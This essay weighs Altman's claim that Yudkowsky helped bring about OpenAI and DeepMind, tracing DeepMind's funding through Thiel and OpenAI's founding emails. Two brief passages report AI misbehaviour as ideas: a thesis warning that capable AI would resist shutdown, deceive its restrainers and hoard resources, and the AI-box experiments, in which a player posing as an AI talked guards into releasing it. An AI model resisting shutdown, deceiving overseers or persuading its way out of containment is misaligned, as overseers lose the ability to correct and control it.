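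This argument is harder to rebut than Altman's because it doesn't require Yudkowsky to have done more than anyone else. Even a small share of an enormous harm is a large harm. It also applies to him more than to most people, because the premise is his own. He could answer that OpenAI, or something just as bad, would have started without him, or that the warnings have done good on the same scale. He roughly implied the latter when he took credit for the world's awareness of the danger. He could fairly add that the founders did the opposite of what he advised, though that would reduce only the blame he deserves, not the effect he had.

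Yudkowsky has described another way that concern about safety can speed up AI. On the podcast he said the key idea behind ChatGPT was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. He credited the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He said that companies take one or two ideas from the alignment field, go as far as those ideas allow and then press on anyway. If he is right, some of the acceleration came from research meant to make AI safe. But it would be odd to attribute that part to Yudkowsky, since in the same interview he named Christiano as his main technical opponent.

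*How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?* (Ezra's Bookshelf, 2025), a notice of Yudkowsky's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, points out that many people Yudkowsky influenced have gone on to work for AI companies. This fits the view that he supplied his opponents with staff. But they might have taken these jobs even if they had never read him, and some may have joined to make the companies safer.

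### Those who think he improved the choice of builders

The LessWrong commenter who doubted the "admission" thought Yudkowsky would be completely wrong to feel that way. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from the finance industry or from "blind mercenary orgs" such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It seemed a clear win that OpenAI and DeepMind were leading instead, and the commenter credited Yudkowsky for it.

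The commenter accepts nearly everything in Altman's three grounds and treats it as cause for praise, but for a different reason. Altman's argument for a slow takeoff depends on when AGI arrives, while the commenter cares about who builds it. Someone could reject Altman's argument entirely and still accept the commenter's.

Two of the companies on the commenter's list of bad alternatives are now closely involved, which complicates the commenter's argument. Yudkowsky spoke on the podcast of "counting DeepMind as part of Google and counting OpenAI as part of Microsoft". The commenter could answer that DeepMind has kept its own culture inside Google, and that a careful laboratory with a careless owner is better than no careful laboratory. That is plausible while the owner and the laboratory want the same thing, but less reassuring if they disagree.

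Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that it doesn't matter who gets superintelligence first, because everybody dies whoever it is. He did think some organisations were better than others. Redwood Research, a small safety group, was the only one he really trusted, and he was still unsure whether the leaders of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded out of concern about safety, were focused enough on the problem. But he didn't believe that any of these organisations knew how to make a superintelligence safe. He therefore thought that making careless builders fairly careful would gain very little, because they would still fail.

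The commenter's argument therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary care greatly improves the odds, Yudkowsky may have done a lot of good by getting people who at least knew about the problem to start the leading companies. If such care makes almost no difference, his influence on those companies only shortened the time the world had left.

### OpenAI judged on its own record

Other writers have considered whether OpenAI was good for the world without discussing Altman's remark or Yudkowsky's part in starting the company. Their judgements matter here because Yudkowsky deserves thanks for helping to start OpenAI only if it was worth starting.

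In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a researcher who had worked at MIRI argued that OpenAI had, on balance, reduced the risk of extinction. Its products were useful enough to get the public's attention and unreliable enough to show what could go wrong, so people could now discuss AI in concrete terms. The researcher thought critics attacked OpenAI more than its rivals partly because it was more open about its work, and feared that this would teach other companies to say less. The researcher still put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20 per cent.

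The same post called for banning Microsoft from training large AI models because it had released them recklessly. A commenter found this combination of views strange, arguing that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had partnered with it. The commenter thought this had been fairly predictable, so any verdict on OpenAI had to include its decision to partner with Microsoft.

Another commenter tried to weigh the benefits and harms of OpenAI's work by imagining two extreme worlds. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computers are cheap enough, whatever researchers do. OpenAI can't bring that date forward, but it can make the intermediate systems appear earlier. This gives researchers something to study and the public some warning, so its work only helps. In the second world, computers are already cheap enough, and AGI has to wait for a series of discoveries. Each discovery OpenAI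 makes early brings AGI closer. OpenAI deserves no credit for raising the alarm in this world, because the alarming systems would have appeared anyway, with more time left before AGI.

The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second. In the commenter's view, OpenAI was better than most companies that might have taken its place, perhaps nine out of ten, because it had a charter, an unusual legal structure and published plans for dealing with the risks. But the commenter didn't think this made up for the time lost. Something like ChatGPT, the commenter guessed, would have appeared three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on making its language models much larger and on training them with human feedback. The commenter was not confident in this estimate and asked for better ones.

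The commenter who had objected about Microsoft thought Google was probably only about six months from a release of its own. This is compatible with the estimate of three to seven years, because six months is the delay if OpenAI had done all its research but not released ChatGPT. The longer estimate also removes OpenAI's earlier bets, which Google's researchers could learn from. It is more relevant to judging Yudkowsky, because whatever he contributed came before those bets. He would be responsible for that difference only if nobody else had started a similar company in the meantime.

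### How critics have used the remark

Critics of the risk writers have drawn two lessons from this. One is that the warnings backfired. The LessWrong commenter who spoke of an "admission" made that case against Yudkowsky personally. The argument is serious because warning people that a technology could end the world also tells them that it could be extraordinarily powerful, and some of them will want it for that reason. Yudkowsky acknowledged this risk when he kept the name of the leading project from his listeners. But Altman's remark is weak evidence that the warnings backfired on the scale he described, because it rests on one founder's memory.

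The warnings also worked as advertising. A participant in a debate on the effective altruists' forum wrote that Altman's conduct seemed "entirely consistent" with that of someone who had played up the risk to win money and support, then played it down once safety became less profitable. But Altman may also have been sincerely worried and later become less so, or given in to competition. Even if the suspicion about him is right, he would have used Yudkowsky's warnings as a sales pitch without Yudkowsky's cooperation. Yudkowsky wants airstrikes on illegal data centres, which hardly helps the companies that run them, but a company can easily repeat his claim about how important AI is and leave out the rest.

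Yudkowsky answered a related complaint in the session with the podcast's listeners, some of whom had dismissed him as just the latest of many people to predict the end of the world. He said that people have to look at how AI systems work to find out whether they are dangerous, and can't find out by psychoanalysing those who talk about the danger. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger was made up because it is useful for advertising, but it doesn't answer those who say the warnings backfired. They can agree with him that AI is dangerous and blame him for the warnings for that very reason.

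## Yudkowsky's part in the funding of DeepMind

Statement 2, that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded, is the easiest of Altman's three grounds to check, because it concerns one company, one investor and a few days in August 2010, and journalists have since interviewed several of the people involved. The investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who by then had his own venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders. Sebastian Mallaby tells much the same story in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about Hassabis and the company. How much DeepMind needed the introduction is harder to establish.

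### What Shane Legg owed to Yudkowsky

According to Mallaby, Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about seventeen, so he didn't need Yudkowsky to interest him in it. He had been a chess prodigy, then a games designer, then a neuroscientist. Mustafa Suleyman, who had set up a telephone helpline and worked on human rights policy, joined because his best friend was Hassabis's younger brother. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, but Hassabis's came through the third founder, Shane Legg.

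Legg, a mathematician from New Zealand, worked in the late 1990s at Webmind, the New York company of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, so he already knew people who hoped to build thinking machines before Yudkowsky had an institute. He then took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had mathematically described a perfectly intelligent agent called AIXI. The agent considers every pattern a computer could in principle generate that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward overall. No real machine could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, but it gave Legg an exact definition of what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a person. He called his 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*.

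According to a summary of Mallaby's book on the blog tianpan.co (2026), the thesis ended by warning that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, deceive anyone who tried to restrain it and gather more resources than its task required, because each of these would help it reach almost any goal. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for years. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, Yudkowsky's site, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century". Hagey describes Yudkowsky's influence on one of DeepMind's three founders, and Legg was the only one of them who already moved in Yudkowsky's circle.

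It's hard to say how large this debt was. Legg got his mathematics from Hutter and had worked on AI before he could have read much by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could most plausibly have added the expectation that machines would go far beyond human ability, and that this might end badly. But similarity between two people's arguments is weak evidence that one took them from the other, especially in a community small enough for everyone to have read the same things.

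The expectation did matter to DeepMind's origins. In Ferriss's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview, Mallaby traced the company's foundation to a lecture Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and might do things people could not control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he giggled and repeated the question. Unlike the listeners who heard that superintelligence was important and missed that it was dangerous, Legg had taken in both points before he co-founded a company to build it. Metz and colleagues write that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build it.

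If Yudkowsky shaped Legg's thinking, that supports Altman's first ground, that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI, more than the second, that he helped DeepMind get funded. Legg mattered to the funding mainly because he knew where the few people who took AGI seriously met, and Hassabis did not.

### The summit and the party

They met at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Yudkowsky as the conference's host and Thiel as its funder. Thiel had also given money to Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo mentioned this in its report on a later lecture in which Thiel, who had long since turned against Yudkowsky, offered "someone like Greta or Eliezer" as a modern Antichrist. In 2010 the two were still on good terms, and Yudkowsky could introduce people to Thiel.

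According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. Metz and colleagues name only Hassabis as the person Yudkowsky introduced, but their version doesn't conflict with this one.

The accounts conflict about where Hassabis met Thiel. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house and was delighted to see a chessboard in the living room. Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, said that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, caught his interest there and went to his house the next day to make the real pitch. LittleSis also places the meeting at the conference. The summary on tianpan.co has Thiel holding the whole summit at his "California mansion", which seems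 to combine the two events. The conference and the party probably took place within a day or so of each other, and people have probably merged them since.

There is more agreement about what Hassabis said. He said he had "literally one minute" with Thiel, in a room where many other people hoped to pitch to Thiel. He had read everything he could find about Thiel and knew that he had played chess as a junior, so he talked about why chess is such a good game instead of describing his company. He said that a bishop and a knight are worth about the same but move in completely different ways, and that swapping one for the other creates a tension that keeps the game interesting. Thiel hadn't thought of it like that and agreed to a proper meeting.

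The introduction very probably happened, although Mallaby didn't mention Yudkowsky when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations or to Ferriss, which made it sound as if Hassabis did all this by himself. Mallaby was compressing a long book for an audience, and the book itself evidently includes the introduction, since Millicosm's review describes it. A more serious concern is that Metz and Mallaby may both have depended on Hassabis for it, since both spoke to him, Mallaby for more than thirty hours. Even if they did, a founder has little reason to invent a helper, particularly in a story that otherwise highlights his own preparation.

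### The first investment

Founders Fund invested £1.4 million. Metz and colleagues convert this to about $2.25 million, tianpan.co to $1.85 million, and Mallaby rounds it to $2 million. The pound was worth roughly $1.60 in the autumn of 2010, so $2.25 million is the closest. According to Mallaby, this bought half the company at a valuation of $4 million.

Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was intrigued but kept his distance, and that the enthusiast was Luke Nosek, his partner and former PayPal colleague. Nosek had earlier pressed the firm to put more and more money into Elon Musk's SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. The other partners disliked the idea of a company in London, which they considered remote. Nosek promised to fly over for board meetings, took a seat on the board, and in Mallaby's phrase "got Founders Fund across the line". In tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby's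 book, by contrast, Thiel made up his mind in a single meeting, and Hassabis talked him out of moving the company to California. Mallaby's own words deserve more weight than a blog's summary, but both accounts can be true if Thiel was won over quickly and the other partners were not.

The firm's rules also helped, because Thiel let individual partners back ideas they felt strongly about. He believed that all the profit in venture capital comes from a few wild bets, and that a partnership which voted on its investments would end up with companies nobody objected to. Under a more conventional system, the partners' doubts about London might have stopped the deal.

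Yudkowsky's introduction was one of several steps that led to the funding. Legg brought Hassabis to the summit, Yudkowsky got Hassabis a minute of conversation or made it easier to get, Hassabis turned that minute into a meeting, and Nosek argued for the deal inside the firm.

Nobody else is known to have invested a comparable sum at that stage. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives money to work on AI risk, is sometimes named alongside Thiel as an original backer. But in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent. At least one later investor came to DeepMind through Thiel. Musk, who invested about two years after Thiel, met Hassabis at a conference that Thiel's firm had organised. He told Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars in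 case something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow them there. Musk hadn't considered this, and soon bought a stake.

### Could DeepMind have found the money without him?

Hassabis told the New York Times that he had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year, which is the best evidence that Yudkowsky was replaceable. Hassabis had picked out his investor, studied him and chosen an opening line long before August 2010. Somebody that determined would probably have found a way to speak to Thiel at a conference Thiel paid for, either by walking up to him or by asking another guest for an introduction. If that had failed, Hassabis could have tried again at the following year's summit.

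How much credit Yudkowsky deserves depends on how Hassabis came to be at Thiel's house. If Hassabis would have been there anyway, Yudkowsky's introduction saved him from an awkward approach to a stranger. If Hassabis got in because of Yudkowsky, the introduction mattered much more, because a year's preparation would have been no use if he couldn't meet Thiel. Even then, Legg would deserve some of the credit, since Hassabis might not have met Yudkowsky without him.

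Hassabis was also unlikely to give up. When he was a teenager, a games company offered him more than $1 million in today's money to stay, but he turned it down to study computer science. After university he founded a games studio in London and raised money for it, although one supposed venture capitalist gave him too much to drink at lunch and offered him a job trading currencies. Thiel told Mallaby that people with a mission tend to have "one company inside them", and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would happily have done the work at a university, and started a company only because he couldn't.

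Other investors were scarce, however. Mallaby points out that in 2010 AI could not recognise a photograph of a cat, and DeepMind proposed to build a general intelligence with no product along the way. Before Thiel, the nearest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, a financier who told Mallaby that there was something deeply religious about AGI and that building it was like finding God's algorithm. Thiel was therefore not the only person open to the idea, but an investor needed unusual reasons to be interested.

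Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. He was entertaining an audience, and "nobody" is an exaggeration if Gammon was interested, but the terms of the deal support him. Founders seldom give up half of a company for $2 million if they have a better offer. Hassabis refused to move to California, so he wouldn't accept just any terms, but he seems to have had little choice on price. This shows that DeepMind had no good alternative in the autumn of 2010, though one might still have turned up in 2011 or 2012.

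By the end of 2012 another investor would certainly have funded DeepMind. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a system that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than scientists expected. The three then auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind bid but dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind before the end of the year. So if Thiel had never invested, Hassabis would have struggled to find money for about two years.

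Those two years may still have decided whether DeepMind existed. The founders used them to hire researchers before large companies began competing for the same people. Without money, they might have held on and started in 2012, with a smaller lead over everyone else. They might equally have taken jobs at Google, and much of the same research would have gone ahead there. Either outcome would have greatly changed the company's history but perhaps not had much effect on when AGI arrives.

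All of this assumes that only Yudkowsky's introduction was missing. What would have happened if he had never worked on AI is a bigger question. His institute ran the summit, and Thiel had been supporting him and listening to talk of superintelligence for years before Hassabis arrived with a plan to build it. Hagey's excerpt treats that relationship as the start of the AI boom. An investor who already finds the idea plausible is much easier to persuade, and Yudkowsky may have helped DeepMind more by preparing Thiel than by making the introduction. But Thiel chose to fund Yudkowsky, so he must already have had some interest in the subject. Mallaby reports that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because so few others would. Since he looked for unpopular ideas, he might have come across this one without Yudkowsky, though probably later.

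### After the first investment

By late 2012, according to Mallaby, Thiel had decided against investing further in DeepMind because the company had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. The second reason fits an investor who had liked DeepMind for being unfashionable. It also suggests that investors who believed in AI were already easier to find than in 2010, when their scarcity made an introduction to Thiel so valuable.

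Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had agreed to lead DeepMind's third round of funding, in 2013, and Nosek had repeatedly assured Hassabis of its support. But the sums were larger by then, and the other partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed that they had not understood what AGI meant. At the last minute the firm refused to lead the round, though it still contributed. According to tianpan.co, DeepMind had hoped to raise $65 million and got just over $25 million. Of this, $9.2 million came from Founders Fund and $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The founder of Horizons, Solina Chau, had met Hassabis in 2012.

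According to the same summary, DeepMind raised more than $50 million before its sale, so the investment that followed Yudkowsky's introduction was less than 5 per cent of the total. That share understates the investment's importance, since later investors could only buy into a company that already existed, and one of them met Hassabis through Thiel's firm. But Hassabis and his colleagues earned the later money themselves, because those investors were judging a company with staff and results. By 2013 it had a program that could teach itself to play old Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score.

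The failed round also casts some doubt on the idea that funding was easy to get by then. Venture capitalists still hesitated to back a company with no product and no date for one, but the technology giants, who didn't need their money back within ten years, had changed their minds. If DeepMind had been looking for its first investor in 2013, it might well have had to start inside one of those giants.

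Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next decade, more than four thousand times the first investment in the company. Most of what made DeepMind important to the progress of AI, including its victory at the board game Go in 2016, came after the sale and relied on Google's money and computers.

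The introduction is indirectly connected to the sale. Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky, and then met Musk through Thiel's firm. According to Millicosm's review, Musk brought DeepMind to the attention of Larry Page, then the head of Google, by boasting about his stake in it. But Google was looking for AI researchers by 2012 and is unlikely to have overlooked DeepMind for long. It is easier to imagine the later steps happening without Yudkowsky than the earlier ones.

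### Whether statement 2 is true

Statement 2 is true as Altman worded it. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, when there were very few other potential investors, so "helped" is a fair word. The introduction came about through a conference Yudkowsky hosted. Altman was also right that the help was worth more because AGI was disreputable, as the price Thiel paid for half the company confirms.

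The stronger claim, that DeepMind would not have been funded without Yudkowsky, is probably false. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and would most likely have found another way to do so. If he hadn't, he would have faced about two years with little funding before the technology companies came looking for people like him.

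## Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI

Altman's other two grounds are harder to check than the one about DeepMind. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by making an introduction, which people saw and remembered. He isn't known to have done anything similar for OpenAI, such as bringing its founders together, finding them money or advising them, and in 2022 he couldn't remember having met Altman. If he was critical in the decision to start the company (statement 3), it was probably because his ideas had influenced the founders. Statement 1, that he got "many of us" interested in AGI, is broader but presumably covers some of the same people.

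Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The lawyers put many of the founders' private emails in evidence, some of them from before the company had a name, so we can compare the reasoning the founders wrote down in 2015 with what they have said since.

### What drew the founders to AGI

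In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman called himself a "crazy nerd" who grew up on science, computers and science fiction. He said he had always been interested in AI and had worked in an AI lab as an undergraduate, when nothing in the field was working. At nineteen he started a company, Loopt, which Y Combinator funded in its first group in 2005. Yudkowsky didn't begin the essays that made his name until 2006. Altman could have come across Yudkowsky's earlier writing, but few people had, so Altman's interest in AI probably came first.

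Altman also had a more specific reason to take AGI seriously, one that could have persuaded him without any help from Yudkowsky. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his blog, he recalled that his undergraduate adviser was excited about the subject again because brain research suggested that all intelligence might come from a single algorithm. Computer scientists might then have only one thing to find.

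But a student's interest in AI is very different from starting a company to build AGI. Altman spent the ten years in between working on a phone app and then on other people's start-ups. Yudkowsky may have persuaded him during that time that AGI was a serious prospect, and "got many of us interested" could mean only that. Altman knows his own interests best, but he hasn't said when he read Yudkowsky or what he read.

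*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. The films illustrate his fear but probably didn't cause it. Hassabis had already warned him about superintelligent machines around 2012, and in August 2014 Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how such machines might arise and why they would be hard to control. Hassabis and Bostrom both knew Yudkowsky, but Musk didn't mention him in connection with either of them.

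The other founders came from programming and research. Greg Brockman, who had run engineering at the payments company Stripe, has traced his interest to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Ilya Sutskever was one of the two students who built the 2012 image recognition system with Hinton. That neural network beat every rival, which gave him good reason to expect more from the method. In a July 2017 memo to Musk and Brockman, he argued that neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only needed better hardware. He expected researchers to find the remaining algorithms once they had enough computing power. John Schulman researched reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The early emails don't show what attracted him to AGI, though they mention that DeepMind had offered a "John", evidently Schulman,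 $250,000 a year.

None of these statements mentions Yudkowsky, or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the singularity famous. This is only weak evidence against Altman's claim, because people explaining their careers tend to mention childhood films and great scientists more readily than blogs. The founders also had a reason to be discreet, because they needed to hire machine learning researchers, many of whom thought talk of superintelligence was silly. Brockman wrote to Musk in November 2015 that the announcement had to appeal to the research community, and acknowledging Yudkowsky wouldn't have helped with that.

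### Altman's warnings in early 2015

Altman's two blog posts are the best evidence of what he thought before he decided to start OpenAI. In the first, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without bearing them ill will. He also thought that progress might look slow for a long time and then suddenly "go vertical".

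All of this is close to what Yudkowsky had been arguing for more than ten years. But Altman recommended Bostrom's book, which he called the best thing he had seen on the topic, and he didn't mention Yudkowsky in either post.

The second post, which appears in full in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, has two traces of Yudkowsky's circle. One is a reference to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", in which an AI's makers keep it on an isolated computer where it can only talk to its guards. Yudkowsky carried out the best-known trials himself, starting in 2002. He played the AI and used typed messages to persuade people who had agreed to keep him locked in to let him out. Altman used the idea to argue that humans would always be the weak link in any safeguard. He may have got it from Yudkowsky's own account, but he could also have got it from Bostrom or in conversation.

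The other trace is in the acknowledgements, where Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. One was Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. His help with this essay on superintelligence, a few months before Altman proposed OpenAI, is the firmest link between Altman and Yudkowsky from before the company existed. It doesn't show where Altman got his views, because he must have held most of them already to write the draft. Altman gave special thanks to another reader, the AI researcher Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

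In 2015 Altman called for government regulation. He wanted officials to monitor the companies and other groups working on superhuman AI, require safeguards against accidents and pay for safety research. He described that research as "almost entirely separate" from ordinary work on AI, but by 2023 he thought the two were nearly the same. His public position may have been closest to Yudkowsky's in early 2015. He didn't propose a new laboratory in either post, though he did hope that regulation would speed up "the good guys".

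### From the warning to the company

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and that the researchers be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

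This email is the nearest thing to a record of the decision, and its argument has three steps. Yudkowsky's influence is easiest to see in the first, about whether AI can be stopped, since people don't usually consider stopping a technology unless they think it's dangerous. Altman did think AI was dangerous, and had called Bostrom's book the best thing he had read on the subject. The second step, that Google would probably develop it first, was a judgement about the industry. Google had bought DeepMind the year before and already employed Hinton and Sutskever. The third, that a rival should therefore try to beat Google, goes against Yudkowsky's advice, because he thought a race would make disaster more likely.

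By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI. He wanted to use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future, and said safety should be a "first-class requirement". Five people, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious. Regulation had been Altman's main proposal in March, but he now suggested holding back a letter calling for it until the laboratory was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

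In court, Musk gave a different account of how OpenAI began. He testified that he had argued about AI with Larry Page of Google in 2015. Page expected it to create a utopia, and when Musk worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult, Roytburg reported.

This can't be the whole explanation. Metz and colleagues place the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If they are right, it happened about six weeks after Altman proposed the laboratory, and Musk had already agreed to the plan. The insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve, or the two men may have had the same argument more than once. Either way, Musk can speak only for his own motives, and the idea came from Altman. Musk's claim is also a useful comparison for Altman's remark, because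 the two founders each traced OpenAI back to a different person.

Musk's fear of Google is well documented apart from that story. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a summary of the court exhibits, describes a November 2015 email in which Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind" to suggest the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same email he called AI potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence and wrote that "action should follow belief". He told Brockman that they should announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and promised to pay whatever others didn't.

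On the morning of 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. Around the time of the launch, Altman explained OpenAI's purpose to the journalist Steven Levy. According to Elektor's *OpenAI*, he said that everyone should be able to use AI freely, and that it shouldn't be one entity vastly more powerful than any person.

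Within a week, Scott Alexander, a blogger from Yudkowsky's circle, objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He complained that the founders and their critics kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as though it were a microwave. The founders had worried that "Dr. Evil" might get hold of a superintelligence. Alexander answered that this would be wonderful news, because it would mean somebody could control it.

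The founders read this objection. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's post, warned him that openness was "actually very dangerous", and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that the post was about a hard takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI capability), in which open publication could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk wrote back, "Yup." So by the new year Sutskever could discuss the risk writers' ideas using their terms, but they hadn't persuaded him that the company was a mistake.

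### What the trial added

Neither Yudkowsky's name nor Bostrom's appears in The Verge's summaries of the exhibits that the court released between 29 April and 1 May 2026. The exhibits date from 2014 to 2026 and include the main emails about the founding. The item most closely connected to Yudkowsky is the link to Alexander's post, which Hassabis sent after the company had started.

Altman or Musk might have mentioned Yudkowsky while making the decision if he had been critical to it, but they were settling pay, governance and the wording of a press release, and had no need to remind each other why they cared about AI. They also discussed the decision over dinner. Altman told Stratechery that one dinner at the Rosewood hotel has become a legend, but that there were many that summer, including several with Musk. No exhibit can show what anyone said about Yudkowsky at those dinners.

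The trial was mainly about money and control. The judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to ABC News, so they had little reason to ask the founders what they had read. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with Altman and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't establish whether Altman's or Musk's account of how the company began is correct.

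Altman testified that part of the reason he started OpenAI was that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He had put it more strongly in an email to his co-founders, writing that preventing such control was "the reason we started OpenAI" (Courthouse News, *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI*). This was the most useful reason to give both times, because he was arguing against Musk's demand for control in the email and defending himself against Musk when he testified. But he had expressed the same worry to Levy in 2015, when he and Musk were allies, so he probably did believe it.

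### How Yudkowsky's ideas could have reached the founders

The simplest possibility is that OpenAI's founders read Yudkowsky. Altman's remark implies this, and he must have known some of Yudkowsky's ideas by early 2015, since he mentioned the box experiments. Yudkowsky's essays were easy to find, and plenty of programmers in Silicon Valley read them. But the only evidence about Altman from before OpenAI began is one phrase and one name in a list of thanks, and there is even less about Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Schulman.

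There is better evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas reached OpenAI's founders through Bostrom. Altman and Musk both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI, and Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's work. The book discusses Yudkowsky's proposal for how to give a superintelligence good goals, and the two men had published a chapter on the ethics of AI together. Their views were similar enough that Ben Goertzel reviewed them side by side, along with those of two other thinkers (Goertzel, 2015).

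MIRI also considered the book a turning point. In a July 2015 blog post, *An Astounding Year*, it recalled that when the book came out a year earlier, long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI were not part of mainstream discussion. Yudkowsky had by then been writing about those questions for well over a decade. If the founders needed someone to make the danger respectable, Bostrom did so, as an Oxford academic whose book was published by a university press.

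Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the book's effect, but it's hard to say how much. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was still a teenager, so he would probably have written a book on the subject anyway. It might have come out later or made a weaker case. Even a two-year delay would have mattered, because Altman proposed the laboratory less than a year after the book appeared.

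Thiel is another possible link. He had known and funded Yudkowsky for years, and by 2015 he was working with Altman, who mentioned in the June email to Musk that Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator and by then "very involved". Thiel was also among the donors OpenAI named when it launched. He would have been an obvious person for Altman to discuss superintelligence with, but any conversation between them about Yudkowsky is a guess.

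Yudkowsky may also have influenced the founders without any of them reading or hearing about him, because he helped DeepMind get started. Fear of DeepMind appears throughout the emails. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that they would either hire the best people in the world or lose to it. Altman and Musk could also copy DeepMind, which had shown that talented researchers would join a company that openly aimed at AGI. Altman told Stratechery that when he was looking for AGI projects for Y Combinator to fund, there were one or two small ones and then "the big one, DeepMind".

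The founders' fear of DeepMind is the best documented part of this story, but Yudkowsky contributed little to it. DeepMind would probably have found money without him, and by 2015 it belonged to Google. If DeepMind had never existed, Google would still have had Hinton, Sutskever and far more computers than anyone else. Altman might still have sent Musk much the same first email, since it named Google and not DeepMind.

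### Altman's other explanations

Altman has explained the founding of OpenAI many times, and he has given different reasons to different people.

| When | To whom | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Musk | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. |
| December 2015 | Levy | AI should empower individuals and not be a single, vastly powerful entity. |
| February 2023 | Twitter | Yudkowsky was critical in the decision. |
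| 2025 | Stratechery | Building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most exciting and positive things anyone could do. |
| May 2026 | The jury | No one person should control AGI. |

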